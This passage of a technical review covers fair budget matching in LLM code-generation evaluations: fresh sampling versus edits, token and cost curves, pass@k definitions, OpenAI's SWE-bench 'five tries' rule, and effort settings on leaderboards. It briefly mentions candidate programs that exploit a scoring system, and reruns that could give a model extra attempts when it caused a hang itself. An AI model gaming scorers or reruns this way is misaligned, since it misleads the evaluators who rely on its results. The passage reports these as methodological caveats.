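Overall, fresh attempts succeeded far more often than edits, even though hidden tests guided the edits. The difference was significant for both Qwen models but not for Gemma-4-26B, for which edits did slightly better. In a separate run on 62 programs by Mistral-Small-24B, fresh attempts succeeded 11.9% of the time and edits 0.6%. With only public tests, fresh attempts succeeded 12.4% of the time and edits 10.7%, but the sample of 44 programs was too small to show which method was better.

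The suspicious lines were probably better places to edit than random ones. Across the three main models combined, editing the suspicious lines fixed 11 programs that editing random lines did not, and the reverse was true of only one program. No single model showed a significant difference after correction for multiple tests, so Jha calls this result suggestive. It is still consistent with the other results if test output contains useful information but restricting the model to a few lines hurts more than that information helps. The experiment did not test showing the model the suspicious lines while still letting it rewrite the whole program.

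Jha found a form of anchoring here too. In 48.9% of attempts to rewrite the suspicious lines, the model reproduced exactly the code that Jha had removed. When Jha counted only attempts that changed the program, the lead of fresh programs over edits narrowed to 11.3% against 8.5%. Widening the edits from a median of one line to five almost eliminated exact copies, but edits still did not beat fresh attempts.

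#### The same comparison in tokens

Comparing by number of attempts favors fresh programs, because an edit used 21.7 generated tokens on average and a fresh program used 371.1. Sixteen edits therefore use about 347 tokens, slightly fewer than one fresh program, but together they fixed 6.8% of the programs, while a single fresh attempt fixed 10.1%.

Edits are therefore the better choice only when the budget is too small for one complete program. Half of the programs that edits could fix were fixed on at least 15 of the 16 attempts, so more attempts would probably fix few others and not change this result. Counting prompt tokens would make edits look worse, because each edit prompt contains the rest of the program. The threshold of about 372 tokens is an average over very different tasks, and the length of a fresh program ranges from 119 to 1,213 tokens depending on the model and benchmark.

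### Faults in the researchers' own software

Verma, İşcan and Jha all found faults in the software that ran their experiments. Several would have produced believable but wrong comparisons.

Some faults affected the control conditions. Verma at first used greedy decoding for retries, so the model returned the same program each time and blind resampling could not help. Verma also found a token limit that constrained one condition but not another. Jha's random edits sometimes landed in comments, where they could not fix anything, so the placebo was too easy to beat.

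Other errors made working code look wrong. Verma's software removed the indentation that Python needs from the start of programs. Jha's did not recognise the marker that ends an edit, so the model kept writing, and 13.4% of edits at the suspicious lines produced invalid code. It also counted LiveCodeBench programs as failures when they had only reached the token limit, which affected 78 of 160 programs for one model and 70 of 160 for another. One correct HumanEval solution took about 5.1 seconds to run, so with a five-second time limit it passed or failed depending on how busy the computer was.

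In an earlier version, İşcan's analysis mistakenly merged results from different models on the same task, which reduced 290 pairs to 202. İşcan also withdrew a reported gain of 6.0 points for a method of distributing attempts, because the gain disappeared when every method had the same number of samples.

### Larger models and software agents

The three placebo studies tested open models with at most 32 billion parameters, without extended reasoning, on short Python programs. Frontier models now solve most of these tasks on the first attempt, so repeating the experiments with them would produce few failures to study. Four experiments on larger models or agents test parts of the question, but none repeats Verma's four conditions.

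Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Drag*, tested whether reasoning models also anchor on wrong answers. They gave 11 models problems with one or two incorrect solutions in the prompt and told them to check each solution before writing their own. On four mathematics competitions, one wrong solution lowered the accuracy of GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model, by 27 to 38 points. Frontier models lost much less. The change in accuracy ranged from +1 to −6 points for GPT-5 and from 0 to −4 for Gemini 3 Pro.

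Telling the open models that the solution was wrong did not remove the effect. On a number puzzle whose answers can be drawn as trees, their new answers were also structurally closer to the wrong solution than answers written without it. The results support Verma's account of anchoring and suggest that anchoring hurts strong models' performance only slightly. However, the wrong solutions came from a few open models, so the frontier models were not shown their own mistakes. The only coding benchmark tested reasoning about code, and the researchers did not run the frontier models on it.

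In *To Run or Not to Run*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) measured the value of test results to software agents on 200 tasks from SWE-bench Lite and Verified. They either let the agents run code freely or told them not to run tests and left the projects' dependencies uninstalled.

| Agent and benchmark | Without running tests | With tests |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code (Sonnet 4.5), Lite | 63% | 64% |
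| Claude Code (Sonnet 4.5), Verified | 64% | 67% |
| Codex (GPT-5.2), Lite | 74% | 73% |
| Codex (GPT-5.2), Verified | 73% | 75% |

The average difference was 1.25 points, and none of the four differences was significant. Claude Code also used 56 to 62% fewer tokens without tests. With 100 tasks per comparison, a benefit of a few points could easily go undetected, and Claude Code still ran some tests despite the instruction. When the researchers blocked test commands outright on Verified, Claude Code solved 63%. The agents may also have needed tests less than usual because they remembered some of the fixes, a known problem with Verified.

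The benefit was small partly because, in 81 to 100% of the cases these agents failed, their final code had passed the tests they chose to run, so the results gave them no reason to change it. This resembles Jha's finding about public tests.

An agent can benefit from the work it did in a stopped run, as Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2026) found in *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart*. Their system monitors an agent on SWE-bench Verified, stops runs that seem likely to fail and starts again. With Qwen3.6-27B, the agent solved 66.6% of tasks without restarts, 66.8% when it restarted from scratch, and 71.8% when it restarted and could inspect and reuse the code changes from the stopped run.

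This is the opposite of Verma's result, but here the old changes were available through an optional tool, and the new run began without the earlier conversation. Wang and colleagues avoided written summaries because they had seen summaries anchor the agent to faulty reasoning. Old changes may also help more in a large project, where finding the right file takes many steps, than in a short function that a model can quickly rewrite. The system did not offer changes from an unrelated run as a placebo, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the content of the old changes.

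Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Repair or Resample?*, also found an advantage for targeted repair, in teams of LLM agents working on web tasks. They replayed each of 536 failed runs up to a suspicious step, corrected the agents there and let them continue. One correction per run repaired 20.15% of the failures, while up to three complete reruns repaired at most 6.90%. However, the reruns used a temperature of 0, and about 68% of those without guidance repeated the original failure, so a higher temperature might have narrowed the gap.

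## Matching budgets in calls, tokens and money

A method can score higher simply by making more model calls, so a fair comparison gives every method the same budget. But two methods with equal budgets in one unit can have very different budgets in another.

The table uses invented figures to compare three ways of attempting a problem. The problem statement and every program are 500 tokens long, and each error message adds 100. The small model costs $1 per million input tokens and $5 per million output tokens, and it writes a program in 10 seconds. The large model costs ten times as much per token and takes 20 seconds.

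| Method | Calls | Tokens | Cost of 1,000 problems | Waiting time per problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five parallel samples, small model | 5 | 5,000 | $15.00 | 10 seconds |
| One program and four repairs, small model | 5 | 7,400 | $17.40 | 50 seconds |
| One sample, large model | 1 | 1,000 | $30.00 | 20 seconds |

Sampling and repair make the same number of calls, but repair uses 48% more tokens because its prompts are longer, and it takes five times as long because its calls run sequentially. The large model uses the fewest tokens but costs the most. A budget of 5,000 tokens per problem would allow five samples from the large model, but a budget of 1.5 cents, which pays for five samples from the small model, would not cover one.

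Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2024) argue in *AI Agents That Matter* that the right unit depends on the question. Researchers testing whether a design is better can count computation, which does not change with the market. Someone choosing a product needs prices, and technical substitutes for price can mislead. In June 2024, one provider charged twice as much for Mixtral 8x7B as for Llama 2 13B. A chart from Mixtral's developer made the two look about equally expensive because it counted only the parameters each model uses per token.

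### Simple retries against elaborate agents

In the spring of 2024, Kapoor and colleagues measured both the accuracy and the cost of three well-known coding agents on HumanEval. LDB debugs a failed program by following its execution, LATS searches through alternative programs, and Reflexion has the model explain a failure before trying again. The researchers compared them with three much simpler methods, each of which stops at the first program that passes the example tests in the problem statement:

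- **Retry** calls GPT-4 up to five times at temperature 0, relying on the small differences between runs.
- **Warming** does the same but raises the temperature to 0.3 and then 0.5.
- **Escalation** starts with a cheap model, Llama-3 8B, and moves through GPT-3.5 and Llama-3 70B to GPT-4.

The table gives averages over five runs, at April 2024 prices.

| Method | Problems solved | Cost of all 164 problems |
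|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, one call | 73.9% | $0.05 |
| Escalation | 85.0% | $0.27 |
| GPT-4, one call | 89.6% | $1.93 |
| LDB (GPT-4, with GPT-3.5 as debugger) | 91.0% | $2.19 |
| Warming (GPT-4) | 93.2% | $2.45 |
| Retry (GPT-4) | 92.0% | $2.51 |
| Reflexion (GPT-4) | 87.8% | $3.90 |
| LDB (GPT-4) | 93.3% | $6.36 |
| LATS (GPT-4) | 88.0% | $134.50 |

Warming matched the best agent's accuracy, within the margin of error, at 39% of the cost. LATS cost 55 times as much as warming and solved fewer problems. The researchers knew of no paper that had proposed an agent and compared it with retry, warming or escalation on HumanEval. Without such a comparison, readers could easily credit planning or reflection with a gain that came from the extra calls.

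Escalation solved fewer problems than a single GPT-4 call because wrong programs from the cheap models sometimes passed the example tests, which ended the search. With the June 2023 versions of the OpenAI models, however, escalation solved 87.6% of problems for $0.42, while a single GPT-4 call solved 86.5% for $2.94.

These results are now dated, and even at the time, GPT-4's first attempts scored high enough on HumanEval to leave little room for improvement. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that elaborate methods might help more on harder tasks, such as those in SWE-bench.

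### One large model or several small samples

Hassid, Remez and colleagues (2024), in *The Larger the Better?*, asked whether a fixed amount of computation is better used for one sample from a large model or several from a small one. They tested Code Llama models with 7, 13, 34 and 70 billion parameters, and measured computation both in FLOPs (the number of arithmetic operations) and in running time on a machine with eight graphics processors. One sample from the 70B model takes as many FLOPs as 10.4 samples from the 7B model, and as much running time as 14.2.

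The first row below gives the FLOPs for each option, with one 7B sample counted as 1. The other rows give pass@k.

| | One 70B sample | Four 13B samples | Four 7B samples | Sixteen 7B samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computation | 10.4 | 7.8 | 4 | 16 |
| HumanEval | 46.7% | 56.2% | 48.9% | 68.7% |
| MBPP | 57.3% | 62.5% | 57.3% | 71.6% |
| APPS, introductory | 22.6% | 23.1% | 12.1% | 23.0% |
| APPS, interview | 5.5% | 5.9% | 2.7% | 6.1% |
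| APPS, competition | 1.7% | 2.1% | 0.5% | 1.6% |

Four 13B samples beat one 70B sample on every benchmark with 25% less computation, though only narrowly on APPS. Four 7B samples were enough to match the 70B sample on the two easier benchmarks. On APPS, the 7B model needed sixteen samples to roughly match it, which took more computation than the single 70B sample. A small model therefore has to solve the problems reasonably often before extra samples can make up for its size.

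Whether the budget is measured in FLOPs or time can change how two models compare. On the introductory APPS problems, the 70B model solved 52.5% with 16 samples, and the 13B model solved 52.8% with 128. Those 128 samples take 5% less time than the 16 from the larger model but use 50% more FLOPs. The models therefore score about the same on an equal time budget, but an equal FLOPs budget allows the 13B model only about 85 samples. Interpolating between the published scores suggests it would then solve about 50%, less than the 70B model.

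These figures are pass@k scores, so they assume that the user has perfect tests. Stroebl and colleagues found that programs that pass the tests are more often wrong when they come from weaker models, so imperfect tests would lower the small model's results more than the large model's.

#### Without unit tests

Hassid and colleagues also tested what happens when the user has no tests and must choose one program. They ranked samples from the 7B model by mean log-probability, the likelihood rule described earlier, using each of the four models in turn to calculate it. To score a ranking, they estimated how often the highest-ranked of k random samples is correct:

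score = Σ passᵢ · C(n − i, k − 1) / C(n, k), for i from 1 to n − k + 1

Here passᵢ is 1 if the sample ranked i-th out of n is correct and 0 otherwise. The fraction is the chance that this sample ranks highest among the k drawn.

In the earlier example, two of ten sampled programs are correct and k = 5. If the correct programs rank first and second, the score is (126 + 70)/252, or 0.778, the same as the estimated pass@5. If they rank second and fifth, the score falls to (70 + 5)/252, or 0.298.

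On HumanEval and MBPP, larger ranking models and more samples both improved the results. But one greedy program from a larger model did better than the program chosen by ranking the 7B model's samples on the same time budget. Adding LEVER, a model trained to recognise correct programs, did not help, probably because it normally relies on test results that this setting excludes. In these experiments, the small model was the better choice only when the user had tests.

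### Equal tokens at unequal prices

*Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada, 2026) compares two systems that use LLMs to discover algorithms. The task was to place 26 circles in a square without overlap and maximize the sum of their radii. The best human result is 2.6340.

OpenEvolve, an open-source system, writes each candidate program in a single model call. Vesper, the researchers' own system, gives each candidate to a coding agent that can run the program and correct it. Vesper therefore produces fewer candidates and spends more tokens on each. Each system had a budget of 40 million tokens. OpenEvolve also had a longer run that cost about as much as Vesper's most expensive run.

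| System and model | Tokens | Cost | Candidates | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vesper, GPT-5.2-Codex | 40 million | $391 | 452 | 2.6360 |
| Vesper, GPT-5.1-Codex-mini | 40 million | $42 | 110 | 2.6359 |
| OpenEvolve, GPT-5.2 | 40 million | $107 | 1,671 | 2.4185 |
| OpenEvolve, GPT-5.2-Codex | 40 million | $245 | 1,510 | 2.5414 |
| OpenEvolve, GPT-5.1-Codex-mini | 40 million | $27 | 1,487 | 2.4809 |
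| OpenEvolve, GPT-5.2, longer run | 146 million | about $392 | 4,239 | 2.502 |

With the same number of tokens, Vesper with GPT-5.2-Codex cost about 3.7 times as much as OpenEvolve with GPT-5.2. When Ishibashi and colleagues equalised the spending, OpenEvolve's score rose to 2.502 and levelled off there. The extra money closed about 38% of the gap, so only part of Vesper's lead was due to its higher spending.

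The equal-cost comparison would be stronger if both systems had used the same model. OpenEvolve scored higher with GPT-5.2-Codex for $245 than with GPT-5.2 for $392, so a longer OpenEvolve run with the Codex model would have been a harder test for Vesper. Vesper's run with the cheapest model, GPT-5.1-Codex-mini, is better evidence for its design. That run cost $42 and beat every OpenEvolve run, including one that cost nine times as much.

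With the same number of tokens, GPT-5.2-Codex cost $391 in Vesper and $245 in OpenEvolve, probably because the two systems used different proportions of input, cached input and output tokens, which have different prices. The researchers estimate that running four agents in parallel cut Vesper's running time with GPT-5.2-Codex from 64 hours to 17, with the same number of tokens.

The evidence covers one task, and the result for each 40-million-token configuration is the better of two runs. The Vesper figures above come from runs without its check for programs that exploit the scoring software, and the researchers removed only scores above 3. With the check, the cheapest model scored 2.6272, still well above OpenEvolve.

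### How often studies match the budget

Kadam's review of 628 studies, introduced earlier, found that 59% reported computation or cost in some form. The share was 69% for studies of methods that use tool feedback, 38% for prompting methods, and 24% for self-refinement, in which a model criticises and revises its own work. Far fewer studies gave the baseline an equal budget. Kadam found no self-refinement study of code quality that compared the method with resampling at a matched budget. Among studies of methods that repeatedly revise code to make it faster, only one included a best-of-five baseline.

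The review covers methods for making code more readable, faster or more secure, so these figures do not describe research on correctness. An LLM extracted the data from the studies, and Kadam reviewed its decisions.

### Ten techniques at four, eight and sixteen calls

Kadam then tested ten techniques with matched numbers of calls. One was best-of-n, which draws n samples and keeps the one that a stated rule ranks highest. Here the rule relied mainly on static analysers, programs that look for faults in code without running it. Six of the other techniques change how the model writes or revises code:

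- adding instructions about quality to the prompt
- planning before writing
- revising in response to analyser warnings
- self-refinement
- having a second model call review the code
- retrieving relevant documents or examples

The last three methods fine-tune the model in different ways. Kadam tested them on two versions of Gemma 4, and the first seven on four models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and gpt-oss-120b.

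The table shows maintainability warnings per thousand lines of code, where lower is better. All methods except the first had up to four calls.

| Model | One call | Self-refinement | Best-of-4 | Revision from analyser warnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.4 | 20.5 | 15.3 | 7.8 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 29.2 | 26.7 | 21.8 | 11.3 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 26.5 | 24.6 | 19.2 | 10.2 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 28.9 | 24.8 | 20.7 | 10.8 |

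Best-of-4 reduces the warnings more than self-refinement does with the same number of calls. A paper that compared self-refinement only with a single call could still present it as a success, because it improves on a single call for every model.

The warning counts favour best-of-n and the analyser loop, because both use analysers to choose or revise programs. Kadam therefore also used four measures that neither method optimises: the complexity of the code, ratings from an LLM judge, and two security benchmarks that run tests and attacks. With four models, this gave 16 comparisons with best-of-n for each of the six techniques that don't involve fine-tuning. Each technique was significantly better than best-of-n in at most 3 and significantly worse in 4 to 9. The analyser loop had a large lead in the table but not on these measures, and the judge rated its code below best-of-n's for all four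 models.

The experiment also shows how a larger budget can make an ineffective technique look useful. With one call, quality instructions increased warnings by 4.0 to 7.1 per thousand lines on all four models. With four calls, the same instructions seemed to reduce warnings by 0.5 to 2.1 compared with a single call. The improvement came from drawing several samples and ranking them, which best-of-n does without the instructions.

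These budgets give each technique the same maximum number of calls. The three techniques that revise code in rounds often stopped early and used about 60% of their allowed calls on average, which puts them at some disadvantage. Kadam reports token use but did not repeat the comparison at equal tokens. An equal-token comparison was impossible for Claude Opus 5.5 because its developer does not report reasoning tokens separately.

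#### Effects on correctness

The results for correctness are less clear. On programming contests held after July 1, 2026, no technique differed significantly from best-of-n or from a single call, but the comparison could have missed differences smaller than about six points. On DeepSWE, a benchmark of long software tasks, four techniques lowered Claude Opus 5.5's score by 6.7 to 8.9 points compared with a single attempt. On older LiveCodeBench problems, four techniques beat best-of-n by 6.4 to 10.7 points with Gemma 4 31B.

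Best-of-n is a weak baseline for correctness here because it selects programs mainly by their analyser warnings. Both Gemma models solved fewer HumanEval+ problems as the number of samples rose. İşcan, whom Kadam cites, tested correctness more directly on small open models and found that none of 26 methods for selecting, checking or repairing programs beat best-of-n when given the same amount of computation.

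### Sixty-six techniques against best-of-n

In a second experiment, Kadam compared 66 published techniques on one model, Gemma 4 31B, with at most 16 calls per task. The techniques included highly cited ones and recent ones with large reported gains. Twenty-nine aim to make code more secure, 22 to make it faster and 15 to make it more readable or maintainable. None mainly targets correctness, although the main security measure counts only programs that also work.

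Of the 66 techniques, 51 improved every measure of their target compared with a single call. Compared with best-of-n at about four calls, only one was better on its main measure by more than the 95% margin of error, while 22 were worse and 43 fell within the margin. The better one was CodeChain, which improved scores from Pylint, a static analyser. With 66 comparisons, chance alone would produce about two such improvements.

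A technique whose result was "within the margin" may still help. On the main security measure, the typical margin was about six points, so Kadam could have missed smaller gains. The comparison also favored best-of-n over the 15 readability techniques, because best-of-n selected programs partly by the Pylint warnings that lower the score on the main readability measure.

Four calls is too large a budget for some techniques and too small for others, so Kadam also compared each family of techniques with a version of best-of-n that used a similar number of calls. The table counts techniques that scored higher on every measure of their target, whether or not the difference was significant.

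| Family | Techniques | Median calls | Better than best-of-n at about 4 calls | Better than best-of-n at a similar number of calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 10 | 1.0 | 0 | 3 |
| Prompting | 10 | 1.9 | 4 | 5 |
| Retrieval | 10 | 3.1 | 2 | 3 |
| Controlled decoding | 10 | 3.8 | 3 | 3 |
| Tool feedback | 10 | 4.9 | 2 | 2 |
| Self-refinement | 6 | 5.1 | 2 | 2 |
| Several agents | 10 | 8.0 | 3 | 1 |
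| Total | 66 | | 16 | 19 |

Matching the budget barely changes the total, but it helps the cheapest families and hurts the most expensive one. The call counts exclude the computation used for training, which took from several hours to a few days per run. How much that computation matters depends on how often people use the model afterwards.

### Capping an agent's tokens

Outside research, organisations often stop an agent once it has spent a set amount. In *Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?*, Nabi, Alam and colleagues (2026) tested what such a cap does and whether telling the agent about it helps.

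The main experiment used 136 short, buggy Python programs. Qwen3-Coder-30B tried to fix each one in a loop, and after each attempt it received only the number of hidden tests passed. The cap of 1,532 tokens, counting both input and output, allowed about two attempts. Some prompts included this budget. Others included a placebo sentence of similar length, which described the task as part of a batch of automated evaluations. Each condition had 544 runs.

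| Condition | Solved | Tokens per run | Tokens per solved task |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cap | 73.5% | 10,088 | 13,720 |
| No cap, budget stated anyway | 76.5% | 9,281 | 12,136 |
| Cap, no added sentence | 53.5% | 630 | 1,179 |
| Cap, placebo sentence | 60.7% | 602 | 992 |
| Cap, budget stated | 57.9% | 609 | 1,053 |

The cap lowered the success rate by 20.0 points and reduced the tokens per solved task about twelvefold. Stating the budget did no better than the placebo, with a difference of −2.8 points (95% interval −6.2 to +0.7). With a tighter cap that allowed about one attempt, the difference was −4.2 points. A running count of the remaining tokens did not help either.

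Stating the budget raised the success rate by 4.4 points compared with adding no sentence, but the placebo sentence raised it by 7.2. Without the placebo, Nabi and colleagues would have reached a different conclusion. They think any added sentence might raise the success rate, but they tested only one placebo, and its mention of an evaluation may have mattered.

The result applies to short repairs by a fairly small open model. Current frontier models might make better use of a stated budget, especially on long tasks where an agent can choose between exploring the project and writing code.

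The twelvefold saving is relative to uncapped runs, a quarter of which continued until they reached a hidden safety limit of 40,000 tokens. Those runs probably used most of the tokens, so a looser cap might have kept more of the successes and still avoided much of the waste. On a second set of 18 programs, caps that allowed about one, two and four attempts gave success rates of 63.0%, 70.8% and 82.4%.

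### Reporting the whole cost-accuracy curve

A ratio such as tokens per solved task is a poor way to choose a method, because it favours methods that solve only the easy problems. In the experiment by Kapoor and colleagues, GPT-3.5's cost per solved problem was about 1/39 of warming's, but it left about 32 more of the 164 problems unsolved. The ratio also doesn't show how many more tokens the last successes need. In the main experiment by Nabi and colleagues, removing the cap used about 47,000 extra tokens for each additional solved task, about 40 times the average per solved task under the cap.

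A cost-accuracy curve avoids this problem by showing the success rate at each level of spending, so readers can look up the rate for their own budget. Kapoor and colleagues recommend drawing the Pareto frontier, the line connecting the methods that no other method beats on both cost and accuracy. They also count mixtures of two methods. For example, using warming on a random 76% of the HumanEval problems and escalation on the rest would cost $1.93, the same as one GPT-4 call per problem, but would solve about 91.2% instead of 89.6%. A single GPT-4 call is therefore not on the frontier, even though no single method in the table is both cheaper and more accurate.

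Curves also show where the ranking changes. Jha's line edits beat fresh programs only when the budget was too small for one complete program, and a comparison at any single budget would not have shown the change. A method with a token cap has to be run separately at each cap to produce the curve, but one large set of samples is enough if the method draws independent samples and stops at the first success.

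Dollar figures go out of date, so Kapoor and colleagues recommend also publishing the number of input and output tokens, so that readers can recalculate the cost at current prices. One-time costs, such as tuning a prompt, should be reported separately because their importance depends on how often people use the system. On a question-answering benchmark, the researchers spent $2.71 tuning a system built on GPT-3.5. This cut its running costs by 53% at similar accuracy, and the savings covered the cost of tuning within 1,350 questions.

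## Comparing published scores across studies

Two pass@1 scores on the same benchmark can come from different sampling budgets. The simplest difference is in n, the number of samples per problem. Yadav, Beniwal and Singh (2024) note in *PythonSaga* that n varies widely between models. In their example, the developers of StarCoder, an open-weight coding model, drew 200 samples per problem when evaluating open models but only 20 when evaluating models behind a paid interface.

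For pass@1, the number of samples per problem affects only the precision of the score. On a benchmark of 164 problems, the standard error from sampling is at most 0.9 percentage points with 20 samples per problem and 0.3 with 200. The number of samples matters more at higher k, where 20 may be too few to estimate pass@k, or a biased formula may give higher scores to studies that drew more samples.

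Yadav and colleagues drew 20 samples per problem from every model on PythonSaga, their benchmark of 185 Python problems. GPT-4 had a pass@1 of 12.4% and a pass@10 of 33.1%. In a breakdown by programming concept, they counted a problem as solved if any of the 20 samples passed. By that measure, GPT-4 solved between 33% and 47% of the problems, depending on the concept. If a later paper quoted GPT-4's PythonSaga score without giving k, readers could not tell which of these figures it was.

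### What OpenAI meant by "5 tries"

*Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (OpenAI, February 2025) also reports results on SWE-bench Verified, where a model has to produce a patch, which is a set of code changes. OpenAI wrote that "all models are given 5 tries to generate a candidate patch", and a model that failed after five attempts got no credit. OpenAI averaged the results over three trials and reran attempts when the system itself failed, for example because a container hung or the grading broke.

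Many readers would take this for pass@5. OpenAI's earlier documents show that it meant something else.

The pass@1 label with a note about a "5-try Agentless Scaffold" goes back to a results chart in OpenAI's *o1 system card* of September 2024, which covers o1-preview and o1-mini. These models had not learned to run code or edit files, so OpenAI used Agentless, an open-source scaffold that makes up for this. OpenAI explains that it chose pass@1 because a model fixing a bug has no access to the hidden tests. For coding questions from its job interviews, it reported pass@128 because candidates receive the tests and could check every program before submitting one.

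The December 2024 version of OpenAI's *o1 system card* describes the calculation. OpenAI ran five tries per task and took the share of correct patches among the tries that produced a non-empty patch. If all five tries came back empty, the task counted as failed. OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini system card* (April 2025) states that the company used this method for every model before o3-mini, including o1-preview.

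Suppose that five tries at a task produce two empty patches, two wrong ones and one correct one. The score for the task depends on the rule:

| Rule | Score |
|---|---|
| Any of the five tries is correct (pass@5) | 100% |
| Share of non-empty patches that are correct (OpenAI's rule) | 33% |
| Share of all five tries that are correct (ordinary pass@1) | 20% |

OpenAI's rule gives the same result, on average, as asking the model again until it produces a non-empty patch and grading only that one. The five tries therefore protect the model from formatting failures but don't give it five chances to be right. If each try is correct with probability s and empty with probability e, the expected score is

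s/(1 − e) × (1 − e⁵)

The score excludes empty tries, so it is higher than the ordinary pass@1 whenever some tries are empty. OpenAI reported 40.9% for o1 in December 2024. If 10% of tries had been empty on every task, the ordinary pass@1 would have been 36.8%, and with 20% empty it would have been 32.7%. The system cards do not give the share of tries that were empty, so the score cannot be converted exactly.

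OpenAI changed its method for o3-mini, o3 and o4-mini. It ran these models in an internal scaffold with tools for editing and debugging, and averaged four tries to calculate pass@1. OpenAI notes that errors had little effect on these results, unlike with Agentless. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes the same four-try method. A chart that compares o1 with o3 therefore mixes two scaffolds and two ways of treating empty patches, although both scores are called pass@1.

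The set of tasks also varied. In the September 2024 card, GPT-4o's score of 33.2% covers all 500 tasks, while the other models' scores cover only 477 because of system problems. GPT-4o solved 166 tasks, and up to 23 of them could be among the 23 excluded for the other models, so its score on the 477 would be between 30.0% and 34.8%. The version of o1-mini with safety measures scored 35.8%, above that whole range, but the version without them scored 31.6% and could be ahead of GPT-4o or behind it.

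### Effort and limits in current releases

Developers now let users set a model's effort, which controls how much it reasons during an attempt. Two scores that each come from a single attempt can therefore involve very different amounts of computation. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, that model can coordinate more than a thousand subagents, so a single attempt may include a lot of parallel work.

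OpenAI and Anthropic choose the effort level differently. In OpenAI's September 2026 release page, *GPT-6 Astra*, each score is "the maximum at any effort". Anthropic reports scores at the highest available effort unless it notes otherwise. These rules can give different results because more effort does not always raise the score. In June 2026, Anthropic corrected its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5, which had done best on Vending-Bench, a simulated business, at high rather than maximum effort.

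Taking the maximum also favours lucky results. If five effort levels were equally good and each score had an independent error of one point, the best of the five would be about 1.2 points too high on average. OpenAI does not say how many runs it used for its scores, so readers cannot tell how large this effect is. Anthropic averaged five trials at maximum effort for Claude Fable 5, according to a summary of the system card on the website Digital Applied (2026).

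Even scores in the same row of a table can come from different effort levels. In Anthropic's table for Fable 5.2, GPT-6 Astra scored 42.8% on the coding benchmark FrontierCode 2.0 at its highest effort, and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored 41.1% at medium effort. The 1.7-point gap therefore doesn't show which model would lead at the same effort.

Limits on an agent's steps can matter more than effort. OpenAI built a new version of ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn software flaws into working attacks, from 20 recent flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. Its previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 5.5%. OpenAI attributes this score to the benchmark's 300-turn limit and reports that Sol scored 11.5% at similar settings when it hit fewer limits. The newer model, Astra, scored 39.0%, which is about 7 times Sol's lower score and 3.4 times its higher one. On a related benchmark, ExploitGym,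 OpenAI removed the six-hour time limit for its own models, but it expects this made little difference because they work quickly.

#### Two budgets for one model

OpenAI reported scores for two sampling budgets on SRE-Bench, where a model has to work out what a compiled program does without seeing its source code. Astra solved 88.0% of the tasks with one attempt and 99.2% within four. Sol solved 55.9% with one attempt and 68.7% within four. Even with four attempts, Sol solved fewer tasks than Astra did with one, so a difference in the number of attempts could not have produced this ranking.

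A reader can also use the two figures to estimate scores for other budgets. If q is the chance that one attempt at a task fails, and attempts are independent, pass@k is 1 minus the average of q^k over the tasks. For Astra, the average of q is 0.12 and the average of q⁴ is 0.008. For any mix of task difficulties, the average of q² must then be between about 0.021 and 0.049, so pass@2 is between 95.1% and 97.9%. The same calculation gives a range of 60.7% to 66.4% for Sol's pass@2. Sol's pass@8, which is beyond the largest measured budget, could be anywhere from 68.8% to 80.2%.

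In Anthropic's scores for BrowseComp, a web research benchmark, a weaker model with a larger budget outscores a stronger one with a smaller budget. In a table compiled by R&D World (2026), Claude Mythos 5 scored 88.0% as a single agent and 93.3% as a team of agents, while the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 scored 84.3% and 88.5%. A reader who saw only Mythos 5's single-agent score and Opus 4.8's team score would think Opus 4.8 was slightly better.

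### Refusals and substitute models

Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, as Anthropic explains in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), but Fable has stronger safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. When these safeguards block a request, another Claude model can answer instead (a fallback), so a single score may include answers from two models.

On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of tasks in a command-line environment, Fable 5 scored 84.3% and Mythos 5 scored 88.0%. Digital Applied reports that Opus 4.8 took over in 20.9% of Fable 5's trials. If Fable 5 and Mythos 5 did equally well on the remaining trials, switching to Opus 4.8 lowered the success rate by about 18 points on the trials where it happened.

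Evaluators disagree about how to count prompts that Fable 5 refuses and Opus 4.8 answers instead. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5 ranked at or near the top in independent tests that included Opus 4.8's answers, but dropped significantly where evaluators counted refusals as failures or measured the two models separately. Either choice is defensible, because someone who buys access to Fable with the fallback on gets the combined performance, whereas someone studying what Fable itself can do needs the refusals reported separately.

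OpenAI's rule is to repeat attempts after a system failure, which is fair when the fault has nothing to do with the model. But a container can also hang because the model started a program that never finishes, and a rerun then gives the model an extra attempt. Readers can judge whether the reruns were fair only if the evaluators report how many attempts they repeated and why.

### Rules on leaderboards

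An independent leaderboard can apply the same rules to every model, but many still mix settings. Mercor's software engineering benchmark, APEX-SWE, ranks models by pass@1 with a margin of error. *Claude Fable 5 tops APEX-SWE with a 20-point lead* (2026) reports 45.3% for Opus 4.8 at high effort and 41.3% for Opus 4.7 at maximum effort. Each score has a margin of 6.3 points, so the ranking is weak evidence that the newer model is better, and the different effort levels make the comparison harder to interpret. Fable 5's score of 65.5% is far enough ahead that the margins don't matter.

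The research group Epoch AI uses one simple scaffold for most of its SWE-bench Verified results. In this scaffold, the model takes one action at a time and receives a reminder of its remaining tokens after each turn. Epoch AI also lists results from other scaffolds, such as Claude Code and Codex, where the model has to call a tool to check its token use. Scores from different scaffolds can be used to compare complete systems, but they don't isolate the effect of the model.

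Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* gives more of the information needed to compare its score with others. The heading states the effort level and the fallback setting. The page reports that the model used 275 million output tokens for the whole set of tests, against a median of 72.8 million for comparable models, and cost $26.54 per task. Readers can therefore see that Fable 5.2 ranked first with an unusually large budget.

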